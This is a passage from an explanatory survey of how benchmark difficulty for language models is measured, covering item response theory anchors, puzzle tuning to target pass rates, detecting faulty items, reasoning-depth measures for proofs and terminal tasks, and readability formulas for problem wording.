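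Items that both panels answered can put the two sets of estimates on one scale. If the item of difficulty 1 has an estimate of 0.5 from the weak panel's answers and −1.5 from the strong panel's, the scales are 2 units apart. Adding 2 to all the strong panel's estimates puts them on the weak panel's scale, including those for items that the weak panel never tried. Solvers who answered both sets of items can link the scales instead. If the panels share neither items nor solvers, a high pass rate could mean easy items or a strong panel, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

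Items used for this purpose are called anchors. Using many is safer, because any one of them may have become easier for a reason unrelated to ability. For instance, if the anchors have leaked into newer models' training data, the newer panel will look stronger than it is and all the other items will look harder than they are.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a reusable anchor set to which the researchers can later attach newly generated items. The anchor set works best for models whose abilities fall within the range of the original panel. It may contain almost no items near the level of a much stronger model, which makes the estimate of that model's ability poor. The method therefore generates harder items for such models.

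The choice of anchor matters when comparing answers across translations of a benchmark. Two 2026 papers use the Rasch model for this but hold different things fixed. *The Masked Advantage* assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, so any change in accuracy counts as a change in the AI model's ability in that language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages, then tests whether each of the other questions is harder or easier than in English.

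If one question has a clumsy translation and models fail it more often, an analyst using the anchor method can attribute the failures to that question. If the analyst instead assumes that each question is equally difficult for both groups, the failures lower the estimated ability. If every translation is equally clumsy, including those of the anchor questions, both methods give lower ability estimates. IRT therefore can't separate wording from ability unless the analyst has some questions whose wording is known to be equally difficult for both groups.

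### Difficulty from people and from models

Easy2Hard-Bench was an early attempt to rate the difficulty of many kinds of questions on a continuous scale. Ding and colleagues used human results for three of its six datasets and model results for the other three.

| Dataset | Whose answers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | Contestants | IRT |
| Codeforces programming problems | Contestants | Glicko-2 |
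| Lichess chess puzzles | Players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K arithmetic | Leaderboard models | IRT |
| ARC science questions | Leaderboard models | IRT |
| WinoGrande commonsense questions | Leaderboard models | IRT |

Glicko-2 is a rating system for competitive games. Ding and colleagues use it to rate problems by treating each attempt as a match between the person and the problem, so a problem that strong solvers fail to solve gets a high rating. Unlike the IRT models above, Glicko-2 allows for people improving between attempts, which is useful on websites where they practise for years.

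The final difficulties all run from 0 to 1, but they aren't comparable across datasets. A difficulty of 0.5 reflects how chess players performed in one dataset and how language models performed in another, with nothing to link the two groups. Even within mathematics, a contest for younger pupils and an advanced contest have different contestants, so pass rates alone can't place their problems on one scale.

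Ding and colleagues checked the three model-based datasets with a survey of 50 people. Each participant saw ten pairs of problems from each dataset and chose the harder one in each pair. Five people judged each pair, which gave majority verdicts on 100 pairs per dataset. The verdicts agreed best with the model-based difficulties on GSM8K. Many participants said they found the ARC and WinoGrande pairs hard to rank, which they did not say about GSM8K.

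The survey measured how hard the problems looked to people, not how often people failed them. It was also small, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to extend it by having GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, rank 2,000 pairs per dataset, but its rankings matched the human ones too poorly on ARC and WinoGrande to replace them.

### Tuning puzzles to a chosen pass rate

Designers of a benchmark that generates its own items can choose a target pass rate and adjust the items until they reach it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *NOLLI* for 15 types of puzzle, ten in both English and Korean and five only in Korean. They aimed for one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, to solve 75% of easy puzzles, 50% of medium ones and 25% of hard ones, plus or minus 10 percentage points.

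For each type of puzzle, a program generates new examples from settings such as the number of filled cells in a sudoku. Choi and colleagues tested the reference model on 100 examples per tier and changed the settings until its accuracy was in the target range. Accuracy also had to differ by at least 10 points between tiers. The English sudokus had 41 filled cells in the easy tier and 33 in the hard one, and the reference model scored 81%, 52% and 23% on the three tiers, from easiest to hardest.

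For the eight types of puzzle that have the same structure in English and Korean, Choi and colleagues tuned the English version and copied its settings to the Korean one. Of the 24 Korean tiers, 21 were in the target range and three were 2 to 7 points too easy. They left these three unchanged because retuning the Korean puzzles until the reference model reached the same scores would have removed any real difference between the languages for that model. With the same settings, English and Korean scores on these puzzles differed by at most 5 points for each of the 12 models that scored above 3% overall.

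All 51 tiers that Choi and colleagues tuned directly ended up in range, but this is weak evidence because they kept adjusting the settings until that happened. An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 puzzles is uncertain by about 10 points, so some settings may have passed because of a lucky sample. Choi and colleagues tested this by generating 50 fresh puzzles for each of 24 tiers. Twenty tiers stayed in range, the other four missed by at most 7 points, and the order from easy to hard held in all eight tasks. With only 50 puzzles per tier, four misses of this size could easily be due to chance. The copied Korean settings, which nobody had tuned, did about as well.

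The difficulty levels carry over to other models much less reliably than their order does. Choi and colleagues also tuned some of the puzzles to two different reference models. The table shows the results for English ciphers (texts the solver has to decode) tuned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (used for tuning) | 82 | 55 | 21 |
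| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47 | 15 | 14 |

A cipher of medium difficulty for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is thus very hard for the other two models. Across the whole benchmark, which tested 12 models, accuracy fell at every step from easy to hard in 255 of the 300 combinations of model and task. One exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on puzzles about Korean kinship terms, which scored 59% on easy, 54% on medium and 77% on hard.

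### Choosing informative items

Difficulty estimates can also reduce the number of items needed to test a model, because an item that the model will almost certainly pass or fail provides little information about its ability. In the two-parameter model, an item's information equals discrimination² × P × (1 − P), where P is the tested model's chance of success. P × (1 − P) is 0.25 at a 50% chance and less than 0.05 at 95%, so with equal discrimination, an item at 95% is about a fifth as informative as one at 50%.

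Hofmann and colleagues use this formula to choose items one at a time. After each answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's ability and gives the model the most informative remaining item. They tested the method on versions of six language models saved at different stages of training. To check whether the estimates applied beyond one benchmark, they used them to predict each model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability. With ten random items, predictions based on accuracy were off by 20.0 places on average. Estimating ability from random items reduced the error to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so most of the benefit comes in short tests.

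Adaptive selection also avoids many items with wrong answer keys, because those tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled items in an adaptive test of 100 items, compared with 0.75 in a random one. But high discrimination only means that models that do well on the rest of the benchmark are more likely to get the item right. If most items mainly test recall, this method will favour items that test recall well and may pass over a few good reasoning items.

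### Using answer patterns to find faulty items

A review like CARTE's can catch faults that make nearly every model fail. A fault that affects only some models is harder to notice because the pass rate may look normal. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* instead looks at which models fail each item. If the Rasch model holds, AI models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other, so no two items should be negatively correlated. An item whose average correlation with the others is very low or negative needs checking, because strong models may be failing it while weaker ones pass.

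One such item from GSM8K asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grading software accepted the correct answer when written as "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Another item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks for a scheming character who is a South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better, presumably because misunderstanding the request led them to avoid the stereotype.

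The researchers used this method to pick 50 suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to reviewers, most of them experts in the subject. In the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50. In GSM8K, they also found 16 faulty items that an earlier revision had missed. A separate check of the first 100 GSM8K items found about 30 to be invalid, 93% of them because of grading problems. Many difficulty estimates for that version of GSM8K therefore partly reflect its grading software.

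The method cannot flag an item that every model fails, because such an item has no correlation with anything, so a check for low pass rates is still necessary. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it needs a different skill from the rest. With few models, or many closely related ones, chance patterns can look like faults. The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the panel every quarter.

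### When models improve

Tiers based on pass rates go out of date as models improve, but IRT can avoid some of this. If a new panel of models is better at everything by the same amount, its estimated abilities rise and the item difficulties stay the same, provided that anchors link the two panels.

Models rarely improve so evenly. If new models become much better at arithmetic but not at tracking dependent steps, the arithmetic items will become easier relative to the others, and a single ability score can't describe the change. The old estimates also give effectively the same maximum difficulty to every item that no model in the original panel solved, as Hofmann and colleagues point out. A stronger model may solve some of these items easily and others not at all, but the scale can't reflect this difference until someone refits it with newer answers.

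### Why failure can't explain itself

If "hard" means that most models fail an item, then reporting that models do badly on hard items is circular. More than 60% of CARTE's panel failed each item that the cut-offs placed in the hard tier, so the panel's average accuracy on those items had to be below 40%. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues accept that low scores on this tier are therefore expected. The three models outside the panel are a fairer test, and all three did worse on medium questions than on easy ones and worst on hard ones. The order of difficulty therefore also holds for models that were not used to set it. But errors in the answer key could produce the same agreement, because they would lower these models' scores too.

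The circularity can also affect how people judge other labels. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) treats the average error rate of a group of models as the ground truth for difficulty, and scores a benchmark's labels by how closely they follow it. This works for labels meant to predict model failure, but perfectly accurate labels for reasoning depth could score low if the models failed for other reasons.

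NOLLI's kinship puzzles show that a puzzle can be harder for a model without requiring deeper reasoning. The solver reads a conversation about a family photograph, follows a chain of relations and picks the right Korean term. The chain shortens from four or five links in the easy tier to two or three in the hard tier, while the number of irrelevant remarks rises from 15 to 112. The hard tier also has more close relatives whose terms differ only subtly. The reference model's accuracy fell from 77% in the easy tier to 31% in the hard tier, so the tiers correctly reflect how often that model fails, but they rank the puzzles in reverse order of reasoning depth.

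A table of right and wrong answers contains no information about the content of the questions, so a more precise estimate of difficulty would not help separate reasoning from wording. If a panel failed the shallow, convoluted marble question as often as the deep, plain one, the Rasch model would give both the same difficulty.

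## Measuring how deep the reasoning goes

To measure reasoning depth, someone has to work out how the steps of a solution depend on each other. One way is to draw a graph with a point for each step and an arrow from one step to another whenever the second uses the result of the first. The work is the number of points. The depth is the number of points on the longest path along the arrows. Here are two exercises with six additions each:

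| Six independent sums | A chain of six sums |
|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 16 + 3 = 19 |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | 19 + 5 = 24 |

Both have work 6. The independent sums have depth 1 because six people could each do one at the same time. The chain has depth 6 because each sum needs the total from the line above.

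*Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions that draw on figures and tables, reports depth separately from width, which is the largest number of steps at any one level of the graph. The independent sums have width 6 and the chain has width 1. The benchmark's 235 questions have a median depth of 3 and a median width of 4.

A written solution can be deeper than the problem requires. If only the final total of the chain matters, a solver can add 3 + 4, 2 + 1 and 6 + 3 at the same time, then 7 + 3 and 9 + 5, then 10 + 14. This still takes six additions, but the longest path is now three. A depth figure may therefore describe only one solution among several. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines depth as the longest path from a premise to the conclusion of a given proof. It stresses that its depth figures apply only to one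 set of proofs, which came from an automatic theorem prover.

### Why length is a poor substitute

Counting steps is easier than drawing a graph. *HippoCamp* (2026) tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) on personal computers, and it uses the number of annotated steps as a proxy for reasoning depth. Most of its questions have between five and eight steps. But either exercise above could be counted as six steps, so the count can't distinguish them. The step-count labels in IndiaFinBench have the same weakness.

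Question length is also a poor measure of reasoning depth. In generated problems, each extra step usually adds a sentence, so deeper problems also take longer to read. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that the prompts for its deduction problems grow linearly with difficulty, but it doesn't separate the effect of deeper reasoning from the effect of longer prompts.

Researchers often measure how deeply an agent reasons by counting its turns. In each turn, the agent sends one or more commands and reads the output. One agent may send six commands in six turns while another puts all six in one script. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, looked at 88 tasks on which Gemini 3 Flash had taken a median of eight turns. When they told other models to use as few turns as possible, the median fell to one.

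The number of tokens (word fragments) a model writes also depends on its habits, because it may keep writing long after it has found the answer.

### The shortest reasoning that is enough

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out this excess. It defines an item's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening part of the model's reasoning that is enough for a correct answer.

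The method splits the model's written reasoning at line breaks and cuts it off before the first line and after each line. At every cut, the method adds a fixed text, beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which makes the model answer immediately. The problem's difficulty is the number of lines before the earliest cut at which the model answers correctly.

The language model Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 lines per problem on the 2025 AIME, but only 29.9 up to the first point where cutting off its reasoning gave a correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues count unsolved problems at their full length, so the average for solved problems is even lower. Qwen3's final answer was right on 58.3% of the problems, while 91.7% had a right answer at some cut. On a third of the problems, the model therefore reached the correct answer but didn't give it as its final answer.

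Some of these early answers may be guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3 got 37% of them right with no written reasoning, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Testing the model after every line also gives it many chances to hit the right option. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, models lost a correct answer on 24% of solved open questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones, while random guessing should produce the opposite pattern. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. Still, a model that tries several candidates in turn may write down the right one before it has any reason to prefer it.

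The length of the shortest sufficient reasoning measures effort better than the full length does, but it doesn't measure depth. A model writes its steps one after another whether or not they depend on each other, so six independent sums could take as many lines as six sums that each depend on the one before. The measure is also undefined for an item that the model never gets right.

### Problems generated to a chosen depth

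A program that generates problems can set the depth directly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, using short stories in which people give, sell, lend, break and repair objects. The depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in the question. A separate setting, from 1 to 6, controls how much distracting structure the story has. At level 1, the story follows one object and has 5 to 8 people. At level 6, it follows five objects and has 18 to 25 people, who appear in several objects' histories and swap things with each other.

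The two settings are independent, so a story can have almost no distractions or many, whether it has one relevant event or ten. The settings give 60 combinations, and the test set has 80 stories for each.

The program first creates the events and only then puts them into words, using several sentence forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Active | Maya lends Omar a kite. |
| Passive | A kite is lent to Omar by Maya. |
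| Cleft | It is Maya who lends Omar a kite. |
| With a verb of deciding | Maya decides to lend Omar a kite. |

The first three change the grammar but not the event. The fourth may change the event too, because someone who decides to lend a kite may not have lent it yet. The wording varies within the stories but isn't a third setting alongside depth and distraction, so comparing the 60 combinations doesn't show how much the wording matters.

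The depth setting also doesn't guarantee that a solver needs every step. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an ivory chess piece goes through ten events, including a loan, an exchange and two breakages, and ends with a sale to Eric Aston Fairbanks. The question is who has the piece at the end, which a reader can answer in one step by finding the last transfer. Zhu and colleagues prevent this shortcut by accepting an answer only if the model also writes out the correct state of the object after each event.

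Questions with the same depth and the same level of distraction can also differ greatly in difficulty. Some questions ask for an object's state, and others leave out an event or a starting fact and ask the model to infer it. Kimi-K2.6, the strongest model overall, scored 83% on the first kind and 26% on the second. Nearly all the other models also scored lower on the second kind. Working backwards from later events to a missing one evidently adds difficulty that the number of events doesn't measure.

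### Steps that a solver can skip

*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) found a similar shortcut in an older dataset about objects that people move between boxes. In the dataset's basic version, the last sentence that names an object always gives its location, however many moves came before.

Logic datasets have a more general version of the problem. A generator typically picks a proof with, say, five steps, states its premises, adds some irrelevant statements and labels the question "depth 5". This guarantees that a five-step proof exists, but there may be a shorter one.

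Even when no shorter proof exists, another proof of the same length may use different steps. Suppose the premises are "a", "if a then b", "if b then c" and so on up to "if e then f", and the goal is to prove f. A solver who can only apply one rule at a time to a known fact must derive b, c, d, e and f in that order, so the depth is 5. If the solver can also merge rules, such as "if b then c" and "if c then d" into "if b then d", there are 42 different proofs, each with five steps, and no step appears in all of them. The shallowest have depth 3, for the same reason that the chain of sums could be done in three rounds.

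Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every possible proof contains it. They checked this by removing each step in turn and testing whether the goal was still provable. The table shows averages for problems with a stated depth of 5 in two datasets.

| Dataset | Levels in the shallowest proof | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 |
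| FLD×2 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 |

ProofWriter's depth label is accurate, but FLD×2's is about twice the depth its problems require. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general rule to a particular individual as a step, and Juran and colleagues don't. Without those steps, FLD×2's stated depth averages 4.35. Juran and colleagues also left out the 35% of FLD×2's depth-5 problems that their rules couldn't solve, some of which may really be deep.

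Whether a step is mandatory depends on which rules the solver may use. Adding rules can create new proofs but never removes old ones, so it can make a mandatory step avoidable but cannot make an avoidable step mandatory.

Juran and colleagues' own generator rejects any problem in which a solver could skip a planned step. They call the number of mandatory steps the "certified depth", but it measures required work, since it also counts steps that don't depend on each other. They record the longest chain of dependent steps separately.

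### Depth of questions that people wrote

Most benchmark questions don't come from a program that records the steps needed to answer them. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draw the graphs for 6,550 questions about long documents from 17 existing datasets. One question asks which of two films came out first. The two release years can be looked up in parallel, so the lookups count as one level of depth. Comparing the years adds a second level, for a depth of 2. A third film would require another lookup, but the depth would still be 2.

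Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, each drew a graph for every question after seeing the correct answer and the relevant passages. Their graphs had the same depth for 65.6% of the questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of depths was only 0.48. Two people then compared the graphs for 40 questions. Neither preferred GPT's graphs more often than Gemini's, so Qin and colleagues used Gemini's throughout.

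Deeper questions were slightly harder for the four models tested. Within a dataset, the models scored 1.6 percentage points lower on questions at the 75th percentile of depth than on those at the 25th, after adjusting for document length, how much evidence the question needed, and how scattered that evidence was. The drop ranged from 0.7 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.8 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The real effect may be larger, because errors in the depth figures would tend to make it look smaller. But depth was not varied experimentally, and the deeper questions may differ from the others in ways that the adjustment missed.

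### How often an agent has to look

A terminal is a window where a user types commands and reads the results. Many benchmarks for agents consist of terminal tasks, such as repairing a program or configuring a server. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues audited six sets of these tasks, four generated by AI and two written or reviewed by people.

They define a task's work as the smallest number of command lines that would complete it if the agent already knew everything about the machine. The depth is the number of turns that have to happen in sequence because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the previous output. The exact definition allows for what the agent doesn't know at the start, such as which version of a program is on the machine:

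depth = min over strategies of (max over possible starting states of (turns needed))

The depth of reasoning is the number of turns that the best strategy needs in the worst case. Suppose a server's settings file has one of two formats, depending on the version. An agent that knows both formats can write a script that checks the version and uses the right one, all in one turn. If the server then stops with an unexpected error, the agent has to read the message and respond in another turn.

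Nobody can compute this minimum for a real task, so Huang and colleagues estimated it. They told an agent that it had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, and stopped it when it reached the cap. The estimated depth is the smallest cap at which either of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash, completed the task, with up to two attempts per cap. They estimated work by counting the lines of the reference solution. TMax has no reference solutions, so for its tasks they counted the commands a model ran.

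| Dataset | Made by | Tasks sampled | Tasks solved | Median work (lines) | Median turns without a cap | Median depth | Depth 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | AI | 100 | 94 | 58 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| SETA | AI | 100 | 91 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| FACET | AI | 210 | 53 | 204 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
| RST | AI | 200 | 58 | 119 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 39 | 37 | 44 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
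| TerminalWorld-Verified | People | 85 | 68 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Of the 734 tasks, 610 came from the AI-generated sets. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 296 of these without a cap, and 278 of those (94%) had a depth of three or less. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten solved tasks had a depth of one, so a model could send every command in its first turn without reading any output. The tasks made by people were not much deeper, although they needed far fewer lines. Huang and colleagues conclude that generating tasks with AI has mostly added work rather than depth.

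The 94% applies only to solved tasks, since a task that no model completes under any cap has no estimated depth. No model solved 314 of the AI-generated tasks, nearly all of them from FACET and RST. If all 314 had a depth above three, the share with a depth of three or less would fall to 46%. Some may be broken or hard for other reasons, so the true figure is probably between 46% and 94%.

This depth also differs from reasoning depth. Huang and colleagues gave the models a chain of ten steps, each of which needed the previous answer, but put all the instructions in a readable file from the start. Both measuring models finished it within three turns by writing a script. The chain has a reasoning depth of 10, but the agent hardly has to look at anything. When the researchers encrypted each step with the previous answer, no model could finish even six steps in three turns. Models also wrote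 about twice as much when they had to finish a depth-1 task in a single turn, which suggests that they replaced looking with reasoning. A shallow terminal task can therefore still require a lot of reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then checked which measures are associated with low pass rates. A negative correlation means that pass rates tend to fall as the measure rises.

| Measure | Rank correlation with pass rate |
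|---|---|
| Labels set during generation (TMax, SETA, RST) | −0.07 to −0.11 |
| Ratings by the authors of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | −0.46 |
| Depth, with work held constant (both human-made sets) | −0.31 |
| Depth, with work held constant (Terminal-Bench 2.0 only) | −0.49 |
| Turns without a cap, with depth held constant (both human-made sets) | +0.06 |

The difficulty labels set during generation barely predict failure. The task authors' ratings predict it much better, which is encouraging for expert judgement given Bramley's negative conclusion about exam questions. Depth predicts failure even among tasks that involve similar amounts of work, and the number of turns doesn't improve the prediction once depth is known.

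The figures don't show whether an author's rating is better than a measured depth. The ratings cover all the Terminal-Bench tasks with published results, while the depth figures cover only solved tasks and adjust for work. On Terminal-Bench alone, the two correlations are about the same size. The two measures also overlap. Among the sampled tasks, 9 of the 11 that authors rated hard had a depth of at least 2, compared with 8 of the 28 others.

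Chance failures could have created some of the link between depth and difficulty. If a task is hard for reasons unrelated to depth, a model may fail both attempts at a cap that is high enough, which raises the task's estimated depth. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the human-made tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had solved in both attempts without a cap. The correlation strengthened to −0.43, so chance failures probably don't explain the link.

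They also built 105 deeper tasks. An AI agent wrote them in a real software environment, adding each part only after carrying it out, so the tasks included problems that came up along the way. The median depth of the 54 tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved was 40. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47% of its attempts.

### Hard for a solver, easy for a model

Logic and computer science offer formal measures of problem difficulty, which don't depend on anyone's opinion or on how a particular model behaves. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) tested whether one of these measures predicts language models' failures.

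The problems are logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its conditions true. For example, "A or B", "not A" and "not B" can't all be true, so together they are unsatisfiable. Programs called solvers decide whether a formula is satisfiable by trying values and backing up when they reach a contradiction. The number of contradictions, or conflicts, measures how much searching the solver did more than how deep the reasoning goes.

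Verma built two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same number of conditions per variable. In a standard proof system, the shortest proofs for the "expander" family grow exponentially with formula size, while those for the "ladder" family grow much more slowly. With about 60 variables, the expander formulas caused an average of 51 times as many conflicts as the ladder formulas in the solver Glucose.

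The language models' accuracy on larger formulas was too low to be informative, so they were tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables. At those sizes, the expander formulas caused only about three and a half times as many conflicts. Each percentage below comes from 60 formulas.

| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (hardest for the solver) | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
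| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random (easiest unsatisfiable family) | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Like the solver, two models did better on the ladder formulas, but Llama 4 did much worse. The average difference across the three models was 1.7 points, well within chance. All three did badly on the random unsatisfiable formulas, although these were the easiest of the three unsatisfiable families for the solver.

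The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. Verma marked only the verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and didn't ask for a proof or a set of values. A model that always answered "satisfiable" would score 100% on the last row and 0% on the others, and Llama 4 got these scores on the two random families. Differences between the families may therefore partly reflect what makes a model say "unsatisfiable" rather than how well it reasons. Mistral Large 3 also gave no verdict on 29% of the formulas, and Verma counted these as wrong answers.

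A second test shows how strongly a problem's form can affect a model. Verma took five formulas based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that four pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only three. Each formula had one standard version and 15 altered versions, with different variable names and a different order of conditions. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was right on all five standard versions but on only 6.7% of the altered ones. Llama 4 failed all five standard versions and also got 6.7% of the altered ones right.

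Llama 3.3 may have recognised the standard version from its training data. This is supported by its errors on satisfiable formulas: it wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable when they resembled the pigeonhole formulas, compared with 2% of similar random formulas. But five formulas is a small sample, and the effect appeared in only one of the two models.

The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a reasoning model. Verma tried one reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, but left it out of the main results because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas. The study shows that a formal measure of hardness doesn't always carry over to language models, but proof length could still affect current models, especially on formulas where the difference is as large as 51 times.

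### What a depth figure has to state

Measuring depth requires defining a step and how much the solver may do at once. If each operation is a step, the deep, plain marble question has a depth of 4. If the solver may evaluate a whole expression in one step, Dan's number is 2 × (12 − 3) + 5, and the depth is 2, the same as in the shallow version. An agent that may run a script can answer the whole question in one turn.

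Anyone reporting a depth figure also has to state whose failures it predicts. Juran and colleagues gave three models 407 problems from their own generator. Each problem requires every planned step, and the models had to decide whether a statement followed from the premises or contradicted them.

| Mandatory steps | Problems | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 29 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
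| 4–7 | 73 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 8–12 | 139 | 13% | 99% | 100% |
| 13 or more | 166 | 10% | 95% | 100% |

At low reasoning effort, the number of steps strongly predicts failure for gpt-oss-120b. Longer texts don't explain the whole decline in accuracy, because it also occurred among problems with fewer than 15 premises, from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more. High reasoning effort raised the model's accuracy on the longest problems only to 13%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every problem, so labeling the longest ones "hard" would be wrong for that model.

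## Measuring how hard the wording is

Measuring wording is easier than measuring reasoning depth, because a program can count words or clauses without knowing how to solve the problem. But each count covers only part of what makes a text hard to understand, and some counts also rise when a problem takes more work to solve.

### Length, rare words and grammar

The simplest measure is length. The convoluted marble questions are nearly twice as long as the plain ones. But extra words can also make a question easier. Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) give one example in *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* They asked the language model Llama2-70B for the lower price per ounce, in cents, of two boxes of macaroni cheese. The model chose the wrong box. When they added a note that a dollar is 100 cents, it correctly answered 16 cents.

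Word frequency shows how unusual the vocabulary is. A program looks up each word's position in a list that runs from the most common word to the rarest, and averages the positions. A rare word like "severally" raises the average a lot. But the list ranks "mean", "odd" and "root" as common words, even when a question uses their special mathematical meanings. A rare word may also be part of what the test is meant to measure, like "enzyme" in a biology question.

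Parse-tree depth measures how complicated the grammar is. A parse tree is a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, until the whole sentence is one group. The depth is the number of layers. Here are two sentences about the same events:

- This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.
- This is the rat that the cat that the dog chased ate.

Most readers will find the sentence that starts with "The rat" much harder, because they have to remember two unfinished clauses at once. But both sentences use the same 12 words, and the harder one's standard parse tree is no deeper.

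Noun phrases are groups of words such as "the four children", and a question with many of them usually has many people and things to keep track of. Adding a fifth child to the marble question would add both noun phrases and a calculation, so the count reflects both the wording and the amount of calculation.

Lexical diversity is often measured as the number of different words divided by the total. The deep, plain marble question has 22 different words out of 32, or 69%. The deep, convoluted one has 37 out of 60, or 62%, so it counts as less varied. The share tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so it only works for comparing texts of similar length. Repetition can also make a question clearer, because a reader who instead sees "marbles", then "glass balls", then "the collection" has to work out that they are the same things.

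### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The best-known readability formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, combines sentence length with word length:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result is an American school grade, and a higher grade means a harder text. The deep, plain marble question has 32 words, five sentences and 45 syllables (reading "12" as "twelve"), so its grade is 0.39 × 6.4 + 11.8 × 1.41 − 15.59, or about 3.5. The deep, convoluted version has 60 words, one sentence and 96 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 60 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59, or about 26.7, which is above grade 12, the last grade in American schools.

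| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow and plain | 6.4 | 1.44 | 3.9 |
| Deep and plain | 6.4 | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| Shallow and convoluted | 60 | 1.62 | 26.9 |
| Deep and convoluted | 60 | 1.60 | 26.7 |

In this example, the formula does what a wording measure should: it separates the plain versions from the convoluted ones, and its grades barely change with depth. The deep versions get slightly lower grades because they replace one "Ana" with "Ben", which has one syllable fewer.

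But sentence length alone accounts for about 21 grades of the 23-grade difference between the plain and convoluted versions. Replacing the four commas in the deep, convoluted question with full stops would lower its grade from 26.7 to 8.0, although the resulting fragments would be harder to follow. Shuffling the words within a sentence wouldn't change the grade. "Ben told Dan that he had won" gets a grade of about −1, although "he" could mean either man. The formula also has no rule for equations or code, which many benchmark questions contain.

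### Does wording predict failure?

Srivatsa and Kochmar tested whether measures like these predict which GSM8K problems a model will fail. They ran four open models (Llama2-13B, Llama2-70B, Mistral-7B and MetaMath-13B) five times on each problem. On the 1,319 test problems, the models' average success rates ranged from 36% to 64%.

They then measured three kinds of features. Linguistic features included length, vocabulary and grammar. Mathematical features included the number and variety of operations in the solution. World-knowledge features covered facts the problem leaves out, such as the number of days in a month. They used simple statistical models to predict from these features whether a language model would get a problem right on all five attempts or on none.

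The number of noun phrases was the most useful of 23 features, ahead of the number and variety of operations. Average word frequency came sixth, the Flesch-Kincaid grade seventh and parse-tree depth ninth. The high rank of noun phrases is hard to interpret because problems that mention more people and things also tend to take more work to solve.

The predictions were not very accurate either. The best feature-based method was right for 72% to 81% of the test problems across the language models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 60% to 78%, which is 3 to 12 points lower depending on the model. This comparison slightly disadvantages the feature-based method, because Srivatsa and Kochmar gave both outcomes equal weight in training, which can lower accuracy when one outcome is more common.

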